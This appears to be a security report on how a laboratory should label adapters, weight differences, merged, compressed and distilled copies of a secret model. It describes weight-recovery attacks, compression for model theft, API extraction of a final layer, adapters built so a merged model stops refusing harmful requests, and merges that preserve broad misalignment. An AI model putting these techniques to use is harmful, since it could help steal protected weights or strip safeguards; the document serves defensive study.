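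Those results are for adapters that largely stored their documents. When an adapter had learned only from answers that followed the instructions, the trained writers recovered 1 to 2 percent. Swadha and colleagues also had an AI agent run the base and adapted models side by side and describe how they differed. On simulated household tasks, the agent's written instructions restored 58 to 71 percent of the adapter's benefit. They also raised the success rate of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 5 to 55 percent. In some cases, though, an agent did as well by trial and error without the adapter.

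Someone who holds an adapter learns much more from it if they also have the base model. Even the keyword part of Swadha and colleagues' weight-reading method used the base model's vocabulary layer, and the part that identified documents was trained on thousands of other adapters for the same base. An outsider with one adapter for a secret model would have neither the vocabulary layer nor the other adapters.

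This suggests that the laboratory should keep the adapter at the private-data level of its training set and lower the adapter's level for P's secrets after review. The level for use is harder to set because it depends on who has access to P. The adapter is useless to outsiders who don't have P, but if P leaks, every adapter the laboratory has shared will work for whoever has P. The laboratory should also assume that an adapter might partly work on a closely related model, such as an earlier checkpoint of P.

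### Vicuna and other weight differences

In March 2023, the research group LMSYS released Vicuna, a chatbot it had fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA on conversations that users had shared. LMSYS published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, to comply with LLaMA's licence, according to its *vicuna weights version*. The *Vicuna Model Card* warns that this "delta model" can't be used directly and that users must add it to the original LLaMA weights. The European Open Source AI Index records the same arrangement for a later model, StableVicuna.

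If one LLaMA weight was 0.0310 and fine-tuning changed it to 0.0302, the published file would contain the difference, −0.0008. A reader can't tell from that whether the original was 0.0310 or −0.2. Subtraction removes almost everything the two models have in common, which is most of what Meta wanted to protect.

Releasing only the difference from LLaMA's weights does not protect the fine-tuning, because anyone with LLaMA could add the difference back and get the complete chatbot. Copies of LLaMA had leaked onto the internet earlier that month, so far more people could do this than Meta had approved. LMSYS soon gave up the arrangement and provided the merged weights directly from version 1.3, in June 2023, according to the version table of FastChat, its software for running such models.

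The laboratory could use weight differences to send a new version of P to a site that already holds the old one. During RL, these updates can be very small. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that fewer than 1 percent of the stored weights in a 30-billion-weight model changed between synchronisations. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) rebuilt each new checkpoint exactly from a patch about 79 times smaller than the full file. At that ratio, a patch of about 25 GB would be enough to update P's 2 TB.

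Under the provenance rule, the patch is critical because it was computed from P. It is probably of little use to someone without P, but it would give the full improvement to a thief who stole last month's checkpoint. The label should therefore depend on whether an older copy might have leaked.

A difference is also dangerous to share with anyone who has the child model, because subtracting it from the child recovers the parent, apart from rounding. If the laboratory shares a merged chat model with one partner and the adapter merged into it with another, the two partners can together recover the parent, P.

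### Several children can disclose the parent

An adversary may not need the adapter. For the recovery of a Mistral model described earlier, Horwitz and colleagues used 12 merged checkpoints that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, or 8 that had gone through a later stage of training on people's preferences. Five were enough for an image classifier and for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion versions came from a public website where hobbyists share them, so recovery didn't need their makers' cooperation. It also used no training data, didn't require running the models, and took under five minutes for Mistral on a cluster of desktop graphics processors.

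The result has several conditions:

- All the children must come from the same parent, although Horwitz and colleagues could detect one that didn't.
- Each child must differ from the parent by a low-rank change, as adapters do.
- The adversary needs several children, and the number varies with the model and the training.

Full fine-tunes fall outside the second condition. Horwitz and colleagues say they are probably the hardest case and leave them to future work. Two other results help to explain why. Liu and colleagues tried and failed to store full fine-tunes as thin matrices, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates, though sparse, have nearly the highest possible rank. These results give reason to expect difficulty, but they don't prove that full fine-tunes are safe. The largest language model in the experiments also had only 7 billion weights, so applying the result to a model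 of P's size is an extrapolation.

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence. They suggested that developers might find a training method that forces an attacker to collect an impractical number of fine-tuned versions of the same model, but they also expected later attacks to need fewer.

A single merged child already has most of P's weights, so recovering P exactly saves little more in training costs. Exact recovery matters more when fine-tuning has removed something. Suppose the laboratory trains eight adapters that each suppress P's most dangerous skill, merges each into a separate copy of P, and tests the copies. All eight pass, so a reviewer labels them internal. Someone who collects all eight might rebuild P with the skill intact.

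This is another case of aggregation, which joins can't account for. The laboratory needs to count how many merged children of each parent it has shared across all recipients, because recipients could pool their files. The laboratory also can't rely on staying just below five or eight, because those numbers worked in 2024 but are not minimum requirements.

### Recovering one ingredient of a merge

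The simplest merge averages two models with the same architecture, weight by weight. If A contributes a share a, the merged model is

M = aA + (1 − a)B.

Anyone who has M, B and a can rearrange this to get

A = (M − (1 − a)B) / a.

For example, if a weight is 0.30 in A and 0.10 in B, an equal merge stores 0.20. Someone who knows B can recover A's weight by computing (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.30. Anyone who has the laboratory's merge of P with a public model can therefore download the public model and recover P.

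Model files store rounded weights, and dividing by a, P's share of the merge, magnifies the rounding error. A common 16-bit format rounds each weight by up to about 0.4 percent. In an equal merge, the division doubles this to about 0.8 percent, which hardly matters. If P contributes only 1 percent of the merge, the error can reach 40 percent of a weight's size, so the recovered model would be noisy.

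Keeping the value of a secret doesn't help much. The merge also satisfies M − B = a(A − B), so M and B determine how every weight changed from B to A, up to one common factor. An adversary can try different values of a, and a value close to the right one gives a model close to A. Even if the laboratory chose a separate value of a for each of 100 layers, the adversary would have only 100 numbers to estimate, compared with a trillion weights in P.

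Keeping B secret protects A better, because a single merge then has two unknowns for every weight. A second merge in different proportions undoes this protection. If M₁ mixes A and B equally and M₂ is one quarter A and three quarters B, then A = 3M₁ − 2M₂, which can be computed without access to B.

Many merges combine several descendants of one base. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (2025) writes these as the base plus a weighted sum of the descendants' weight differences:

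θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + …

Someone with only the base and the merged model can work out the sum of the differences, but not each one. More elaborate methods also discard information. TIES trims small changes and, where the models' changes to a weight have opposite signs, keeps only the changes in one direction. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest. No one can recover the omitted changes by algebra. But these methods keep the base, so if P is the base, the merged model reveals as much about it as any other fine-tune of P. Merges that stack layers are simpler because they copy each chosen layer unchanged.

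The capability rule also works particularly badly for some merged models. If P and the public model have separate origins, their weights don't correspond, and a model made by averaging them may not work at all. A broken model would show no dangerous skills in any test, so it would be made public under the rule. Anyone could then subtract the public model and get P.

### Skills in merged models

A successful merge can keep much of what its source models could do. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the Canadian company Cohere, describes merging expert models trained for different fields into a single model that stayed close to the experts' level in several fields. Merging an expert with its base model also restored much of the general ability that specialised training had damaged.

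Zhou and Rodolà measured how merging affects traits that nobody trained for. They merged an adapter that caused broad misalignment with either another that did the same or a harmless one. The table shows how much of the misalignment remained in Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Partner's share of the merge | Partner has the trait (Qwen / Llama) | Partner lacks the trait (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
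| 10% | 89% / 92% | 78% / 77% |
| 30% | 83% / 88% | 37% / 19% |
| 50% | 95% / 92% | 1% / 0% |

A trait that both components of a merge share survives well, while a trait that only one has can nearly vanish in an equal merge. The skill the adapter was trained for faded more slowly than broad misalignment did. In one Qwen merge with 40 percent from the harmless component, 10 percent of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37 percent of the bad medical advice. A reviewer who checked only for broad misalignment could miss the narrower harm.

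Merging also failed to reproduce a skill that came from training on two tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà used adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activations. An adapter trained on both tasks succeeded 23.7 percent of the time at extracting a secret word that the other model was hiding. No merge of the two single-task adapters succeeded more than 12.6 percent of the time.

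All these merges combined adapters, so the results may not hold when engineers average complete models. The choice of method is also hard to judge. Zhou and Rodolà found that methods such as TIES and DARE did the most damage to both kinds of skill. But *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025), which studied a parent model built to expose private data, found that TIES usually passed on that ability more effectively than simpler methods.

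Some merged models are riskier than any of their components. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that an attacker designs to behave safely on their own but to make the model stop refusing harmful requests once they are merged. The join of the adapters' labels would be too low for the merged model, and testing each adapter separately wouldn't reveal the problem. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* found that merging can also expose personal information from the training data of one of the component models.

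The join is therefore the right default for P's secrets and for private data. For use, the join can be too high or too low, so the laboratory has to test the merged model itself. Even a good test may understate the risk when the other ingredient is public. In the equal merges with a harmless adapter, almost none of the misalignment remained, but anyone with that adapter could subtract its share and recover the original at full strength. The reviewer should set the level for use by what someone could do with the merged file and the public ingredient together.

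## Quantized and pruned copies

Engineers compress models to run them faster and on fewer processors, either by storing the weights less precisely (quantization) or by deleting some of them (pruning). A compressed copy of P has no second ingredient to test or subtract, so the join gives it P's own label. A reviewer who wants to lower that label has to show that compression removed something that contributed to P's sensitivity.

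### How quantization rounds the weights

Engineers usually divide a model's weights into small groups and round each group to its own evenly spaced levels. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, use groups of 128 weights. For b bits per weight, the step between levels is

s = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᵇ − 1).

The file stores each weight as a whole number of steps above the smallest weight in the group. The table shows an invented group of four weights, where the step is 0.005 with 4 bits and 0.025 with 2 bits.

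| Original weight | 4-bit number | Restored from 4 bits | 2-bit number | Restored from 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.030 | 0 | −0.030 | 0 | −0.030 |
| −0.011 | 4 | −0.010 | 1 | −0.005 |
| 0.004 | 7 | 0.005 | 1 | −0.005 |
| 0.045 | 15 | 0.045 | 3 | 0.045 |

Nobody can work out the exact original weights from the copy, because every weight between −0.0125 and −0.0075 becomes the same 4-bit number. The copy still behaves much like the original because the 4-bit errors are small and go in both directions, so they partly cancel when the model adds up thousands of products. With 2 bits, the two middle weights become equal and one changes sign. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ keep the copy's behavior closer to the original's by using sample text to find which errors would most affect the model's output.

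P's trillion weights take up 2 TB at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. A quantized file also stores each group's step and smallest weight. At 16 bits each, these add a quarter of a bit per weight, or about 31 GB for P.

Real 4-bit files are even larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights, takes up about 594 GB, or 4.75 bits per weight (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small subnetworks (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains that only the experts are stored at 4 bits, while the router and several other parts stay at 16 bits.

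Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training, in which the model runs with rounded weights during training and learns to compensate, rather than simply rounding a finished model. Its *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports all benchmark results at 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar method, which keeps 32-bit master weights during training but runs the finished model with 4-bit experts. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 4-bit weights for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. For models like these, the 4-bit file is the product itself, so a reviewer can't treat it as a degraded copy.

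### Accuracy at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, compressed two models with 671 billion weights each. The table shows how far each copy's average score on nine tests fell relative to the 8-bit original. The mixed files give extra bits to selected layers.

| Copy | Model | Size | Average bits per weight | Fall in score |
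|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | DeepSeek-R1 | 377 GB | 4.8 | 0.7% |
| 3-bit, standard | DeepSeek-R1 | 298 GB | 3.8 | 1.8% |
| 3-bit, mixed | DeepSeek-R1 | 281 GB | 3.6 | 0.3% |
| 2-bit, mixed | DeepSeek-R1 | 212 GB | 2.7 | 0.9% |
| 2-bit, standard | DeepSeek-V3 | 228 GB | 2.9 | 8.9% |

The mixed 2-bit file is less than a third the size of the 670 GB original and performed less than 1 percent worse. The standard 2-bit file did much worse, but Zhao and colleagues tested the two methods on different models, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

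Quantization can lower scores on hard tasks much more than the average suggests. With the standard 2-bit file, V3's score fell from 88 to 84 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but from 38 to 15 percent on a mathematics competition. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Storing the weights in 4 bits lowered scores by about a point, using 3 bits was risky, and scores fell up to four times as much on harder tasks as on easier ones.

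Small models lose more accuracy when quantized. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen3 models and tested them on the 30 questions of a 2025 mathematics competition. The 4-billion-weight model scored 77 percent at full precision and, with AWQ, 80 percent at 4 bits and 20 percent at 3 bits. The 30-billion-weight model scored 87, 83 and 73 percent. One question is worth 3.3 points, so the small model's apparent gain at 4 bits is a single answer. At 3 bits, the small model's reasoning also became nearly four times as long on average.

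A compressed model can still have a skill even when its final answer is wrong. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that in up to 52 percent of failures, the compressed model had reached the right answer partway through and then abandoned it. Someone who can check intermediate answers could therefore get more correct answers from such a copy than its score suggests.

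Quantized models can also score worse on long documents. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models with 7 to 72 billion weights, mostly on inputs of more than 64,000 tokens. Two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one percentage point on average, and three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points when it had to find planted facts in long texts in 26 languages, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6 points on the same task with the same method. A laboratory therefore can't use another model's results to predict how much its own copy will lose.

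### Pruning

Pruning a mixture-of-experts model often means deleting whole experts. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed half the experts from a 4-bit version of Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model, without further training. The average score on two sets of coding tests barely changed, from 63.1 to 62.4 percent, but scores fell from 67 to 56 percent on tool use and from 78 to 64 percent on multiple-choice questions. The choice of experts matters a great deal, since the coding average fell to 5.6 percent when Lasby and colleagues removed the least-used ones instead.

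Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, removed half the experts from a Qwen model with 36 billion weights, choosing them mainly by how the model handled code. The model's score went from 89.0 to 89.6 percent on one set of Python problems and from 77.2 to 72.8 percent on another. Its perplexity on general chat more than doubled, from 5.2 to 12.0. Jha also found that the best way of choosing experts for this model did significantly worse on a model from Google's Gemma family.

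These results are a problem for a reviewer who looks at average scores. If the laboratory prunes P into a coding assistant, the assistant might do badly on history, law and conversation but still be as good as P at breaking into computer networks. The reviewer therefore has to test the skill that made P critical.

Jha's pruning method leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so a pruned copy discloses the exact values of some of P's weights, whereas quantization gives approximate values for all of them. Engineers can also combine the two methods, as Lasby and colleagues did. If most of P's weights were in experts, a 4-bit copy with half the experts removed would take up little more than 0.25 TB, about an eighth of the original.

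### Smaller copies restored by training

A thief could accept a compressed file that works badly at first and repair it later, whereas ordinary quantization has to produce a file that runs well immediately. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how small such a file could be. They compressed two Qwen2 models, trained the compressed versions further to restore their performance, and tested them on MMLU. As a control, they gave models with random weights the same training, and these scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The last column shows how much of the original model's lead over the control each compressed copy kept.

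| Model | Bits per weight | Original score | Score after recovery training | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 56.5% | 55.5% | 97% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 56.5% | 54.9% | 95% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 56.5% | 48.4% | 74% |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 70.5% | 65.5% | 88% |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 70.5% | 61.2% | 78% |
| 7 billion weights | 1.5 | 70.5% | 48.5% | 49% |

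The abstract claims 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". The smaller model's results roughly support the lower figure, since it lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits, about a fourteenth of 16 bits. The larger model's results don't, since it lost 5 points at about fivefold compression and 22 points at about elevenfold.

However, the comparison between the two models isn't a fair test of size, because the smaller one had a billion tokens of recovery training, about 0.01 percent of what Qwen2 was originally trained on, while the larger one had 50 million. More training might have closed some of the gap, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

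The claims about still larger models are extrapolations. Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 70B might compress 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They did not run full evaluations on Llama 3 models, and neither model in the table was compressed more than about 28-fold. MMLU also mostly tests knowledge, and the results on reasoning models suggest that performance would drop more on harder tasks.

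Brown and colleagues estimate that compression could shorten a theft over a network from months to days. They assume 32-fold compression of a model with 1.8 trillion weights, which depends on the same extrapolation. A fourfold reduction doesn't depend on it, because developers already run large models at 4 bits.

Brown and colleagues favour a watermark over the other defences they studied. The developer hides a 128-bit message in the weights that records where and when that copy was made. In their experiment, the whole message survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, and adding it took a tenth of a second. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark can help trace a stolen model but doesn't stop the theft. Training a model to resist compression helped less, making it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress.

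### Why a smaller copy may need stricter handling

The 4-bit copy of P should keep P's level for use. If it behaves like the DeepSeek copies, it loses less than 1 percent of P's average score. Quantization can even restore knowledge that a laboratory tried to remove by unlearning. The copy can also keep P's level for secrets, which is high enough for any processed version of P.

But a label describes what a file contains, and the risk of theft also depends on how easily someone can send the file out. Suppose a thief can send out 10 GB a day and has a 1 percent chance of being caught each day. Sending P would take 200 days, and the thief would have a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, chance of finishing undetected. Sending the 4-bit copy would take 50 days, which raises that chance to about 61 percent. The thief gets nearly the same model either way, so the expected harm from the smaller file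 is more than four times as large.

The smaller copy is also useful to more thieves, because a group that could not afford the hardware to run P might be able to run the copy. Zhao and colleagues note that the 8-bit DeepSeek models are too large for a typical machine with eight AI processors, while the 4-bit versions fit.

The copy's smaller size matters mainly for theft over a network, because an employee could carry either P or the copy out on a portable drive. A thief who can run programs on the server that holds P could also compress P there, so the laboratory should protect P as if it were already small. Extra rules for the copy help most against a thief who can take only files that already exist.

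The laboratory could leave both files at critical and add handling rules to the label, such as storing the 4-bit copy on fewer machines and recording every transfer. It could also limit how much data leaves the servers, a defence that Brown and colleagues call one of the most straightforward and effective. It should base that limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful, because a limit that would delay theft of a 2 TB file by a year would delay theft of a 0.25 TB file by only about six weeks.

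### When a coarse copy could have a lower label

Some evidence suggests that very coarse copies barely work, so an engineer might object that none of this applies to them. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, rounded to 2 bits with GPTQ, solved only 4.8 percent of a set of math problems. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-weight model at 1.5 bits scored lower than the uncompressed 1.5-billion-weight model, which anyone could download, so on that test a thief would have gained nothing by stealing the larger one.

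However, the same Qwen3 model solved 78 percent of the problems when it was trained to work with 2-bit weights, so a 2-bit file can hold most of the skill. This doesn't show that a thief could repair the broken copy, because quantization-aware training normally starts from high-precision weights, which the thief wouldn't have. Brown and colleagues' experiment is closer to the thief's situation, since their recovery training started from the compressed weights.

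Before lowering the label of a coarse copy, the laboratory should therefore measure:

- **The restricted skill itself.** The tests should include long, difficult tasks and let the model correct its mistakes. Jha found that one chance to repair faulty code removed the whole penalty for 2-bit quantization.
- **Recovery after further training.** Testers should train the copy with several budgets, including one as large as a serious adversary could afford, because a single small budget can make a recoverable copy look useless.
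- **The gain over public models.** Testers should give the best public model the same training. If the repaired copy is no better at the restricted skill, the copy saves an adversary little.
- **Other copies in circulation.** Two coarse copies that round the weights differently narrow down the originals more than either does alone.

The laboratory should run these tests on P or on a model of similar size, since the published recovery results only cover models with up to 7 billion weights. A good result would justify lowering the copy's level for use, but not its level for secrets. That would need a separate review, because even at one bit per weight the file could hold a trillion bits about P's weights.

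## Distilled models and models trained on outputs

Every compressed copy of P contains some version of P's weights, but the laboratory's distilled student may contain none of them. Everything the student got from P came through the outputs used to train it. The right label therefore depends on which outputs the student was trained on and how much they revealed.

### Text, probabilities and activations

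A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes activations from the text so far, uses them to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, and then picks one token. A student model can learn from the text, the probabilities or the activations.

In distillation on text, P answers a set of questions and the student trains to predict the answers token by token, as it would with any other text. If P wrote the token y, the loss for that step is −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the student gave to y. Training lowers the loss, which makes the student more likely to write what P wrote.

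Probability matching uses P's whole list of probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the standard version in 2015. If P gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), the loss at each step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

It is zero only when the two lists agree. Engineers add it up over all steps, often after flattening both lists so that unlikely tokens count for more.

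Suppose P continues "The server is" with "up" 70 percent of the time, "slow" 20 percent and "down" 10 percent, while the student's probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 percent. The divergence is about 0.085, using natural logarithms. A student trained on text gets only the word sampled from P, perhaps "up", which doesn't show that P gave "slow" twice the probability of "down". If the text included thousands of P's continuations of the same sentence, both methods would teach the student the same thing, because the average text loss differs from the divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student.

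To match activations, engineers train some of the student's layers to produce the same activations as P's layers. A common loss is the squared distance ‖A·h_student − h_P‖², where h_student and h_P are the two models' activations and A is a learned matrix that converts between layers of different widths. Only someone who can run P's weights can do this.

P computes its probabilities from its activations and picks its text from the probabilities. Processing can't add to a leak, so text reveals the least about P and activations the most. The table gives the most information each could hold if P had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 layers of 10,000 numbers, at 16 bits per number. Real outputs reveal far less than these limits.

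| What the student sees | Most bits per token |
|---|---|
| Text | about 17 |
| All of P's probabilities | 1.6 million |
| Activations in every layer | 16 million |

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic considers transcripts of this reasoning the most valuable data for anyone who wants to imitate its Claude models.

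Customers of commercial models usually see only text. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do probability matching on these models because the interface doesn't show them enough information. Most of what people now call distillation is training on a stronger model's text.

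Model interfaces used to reveal more than they do now. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, using only access any customer could buy. Apart from a transformation that the method couldn't determine, the result matched the real weights almost exactly. They also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000.

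Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers suggest is to block requests that both adjust the probabilities of chosen tokens and read probabilities. A final layer of 10,000 by 100,000 weights would be a thousandth of P, and the researchers see no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. They leave open whether such attacks are a greater threat than distillation.

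### A capable student made from public answers

When P answers a customer, the laboratory lowers the reply's label from critical to public. If an outside company buys a million replies and trains a student on them, the student is public, because the training job reads only public text and the join of public labels is public. If an engineer at the laboratory trains the same student on the same replies, but takes them from P's log, her student is critical because the log is critical, even if the two students are identical.

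Nobody has broken a rule, but each release covered one reply to one question, and nobody considered what a million replies might teach together.

A defender of the flow rules could say that the outside student contains nothing the public didn't already have, so a higher label would protect nothing. This argument is good for secrets but weaker for misuse, because turning replies into a working model takes money, skill and time. The puzzle matters if students made this way are good enough to be worth that effort.

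### How much ability a student gains

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 gave an early measurement. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had produced largely with R1. It also trained one of the same base models by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | Weights | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
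|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The largest student in the table has about a twentieth as many weights as R1 and scored 91 percent as high in mathematics and 87 percent as high in coding. The smallest scored about a third as high as R1 in mathematics and a quarter as high in coding, and its science score was not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The 32-billion-weight model gained much more from training on R1's answers than from reinforcement learning alone. The difference was 26 points in mathematics but only 7 in science. The students started from Qwen and Llama models that already had some skills, so training on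 R1's answers accounts for only part of their scores.

Student models may depend less on their teachers now. In *How distillation is used today*, a post from August 2026, Lambert argues that distillation mainly helps at the start of the later stages of training, when a developer needs good examples in a field that is new to its model. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts, which a teacher's answers can't replace. As developers do more of it, the teacher accounts for less of the final result.

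The strongest model is often not the best teacher, either. Lambert reports that the teams behind the leading fully open reasoning data sets struggled greatly to switch to the strongest models, and that an unexpected, smaller model often taught better. In an earlier post, he adds that a new teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse. He also notes there that a student can overtake its teacher. Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. P's level for use is therefore not an upper limit for its students.

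### Anthropic's account of distillation by outside companies

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

- DeepSeek: over 150,000 exchanges, aimed at reasoning and at using Claude to grade other answers
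- Moonshot AI: over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis and the use of tools
- MiniMax: over 13 million, on coding and the use of tools

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and that laboratories routinely use it on their own models. It objects to unauthorised distillation and warns that the resulting models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

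The post includes no logs that outsiders could check. Moonshot AI and MiniMax made no formal response in the first days, according to *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*, an article on the investors' site iTiger. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that Moonshot AI has denied developing its models through distillation. The Chinese government responded in July, after US officials made similar accusations about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson said that the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

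Lambert accepted Anthropic's counts but considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the other two companies' exchanges would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly from MiniMax. For comparison, one Olmo 3 training set, of a kind developers could build this way, had 20 billion. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model but doubted that it was crucial to the companies' success.

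Anthropic's later counts were much higher. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers further cases. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises them as involving seven Chinese laboratories, with over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba and 23 million from Moonshot AI between May and July, and over 12 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Lambert's low estimate for DeepSeek no longer fits counts this large.

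The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which calls distillation the "critical core" of six companies' development. Some of its details are doubtful. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although both teachers came out months after R1. It also names Claude Fable 5 as a significant source for Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect on that model. A controlled comparison of the same student trained with and without Claude's answers would help settle the disagreement, but neither Anthropic's February post nor Lambert provides one.

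### Labelling the collection

One answer to the puzzle is aggregation, since a million replies together can deserve a higher label than any one of them. In an example from Anthropic's February post, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning looks harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like an attempt to build a training set.

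This works well inside the laboratory, where staff can treat a set of P's answers as a single file and assess what a student model would learn from all of it. They could label a thousand answers on assorted topics public and keep a million on network security critical. A running total would catch large sets split into small batches.

A laboratory cannot enforce a label on a customer's computer. It can only notice that someone is collecting outputs and stop selling to them, and the outputs may not all go to one customer. Anthropic found a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its requests with those of unrelated customers. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded its own users' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Those prompts look like ordinary use because real people wrote them for ordinary reasons. A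 company can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as much harder to stop than direct collection.

### Limiting volume and hiding reasoning

Capping each account's use is the obvious way to keep collections small. Three of the campaigns Anthropic has described show how low the cap would have to be. The Alibaba figures come from a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare reports, and the figures for the other two come from Infobae. The last column is a simple average.

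| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Moonshot AI | about 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 282 |

A cap of 100 a day would have forced Zhipu to spread its requests over more accounts but would hardly have affected the other two. A thousand accounts sending 26 requests a day each, fewer than many programmers send, could collect 800,000 examples in about a month. DeepSeek used that many to train the models it distilled from R1. To count requests across accounts, the provider has to pool records of what all its customers ask, and Carlini and colleagues point out that this creates privacy risks.

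Providers can instead make each exchange less useful for distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation, though a wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic has concentrated on hiding Claude's reasoning. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the reasoning it produced, and older Claude models with weaker protections can't read the reasoning of recent ones. These rules amount to a sensitivity label on the reasoning, including a ban on reading up, while the customer still gets the final answer.

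Anthropic said on 12 October 2026 that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times's *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic put the false alarm rate below 0.1 percent, which could still mean up to 1,000 blocked requests per million legitimate ones. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited these figures, and they cover only its own platform. IBTimes UK relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead. No public technical evidence confirms this, but a limit at one company would give distillers a reason to go to another.

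### Labelling the student

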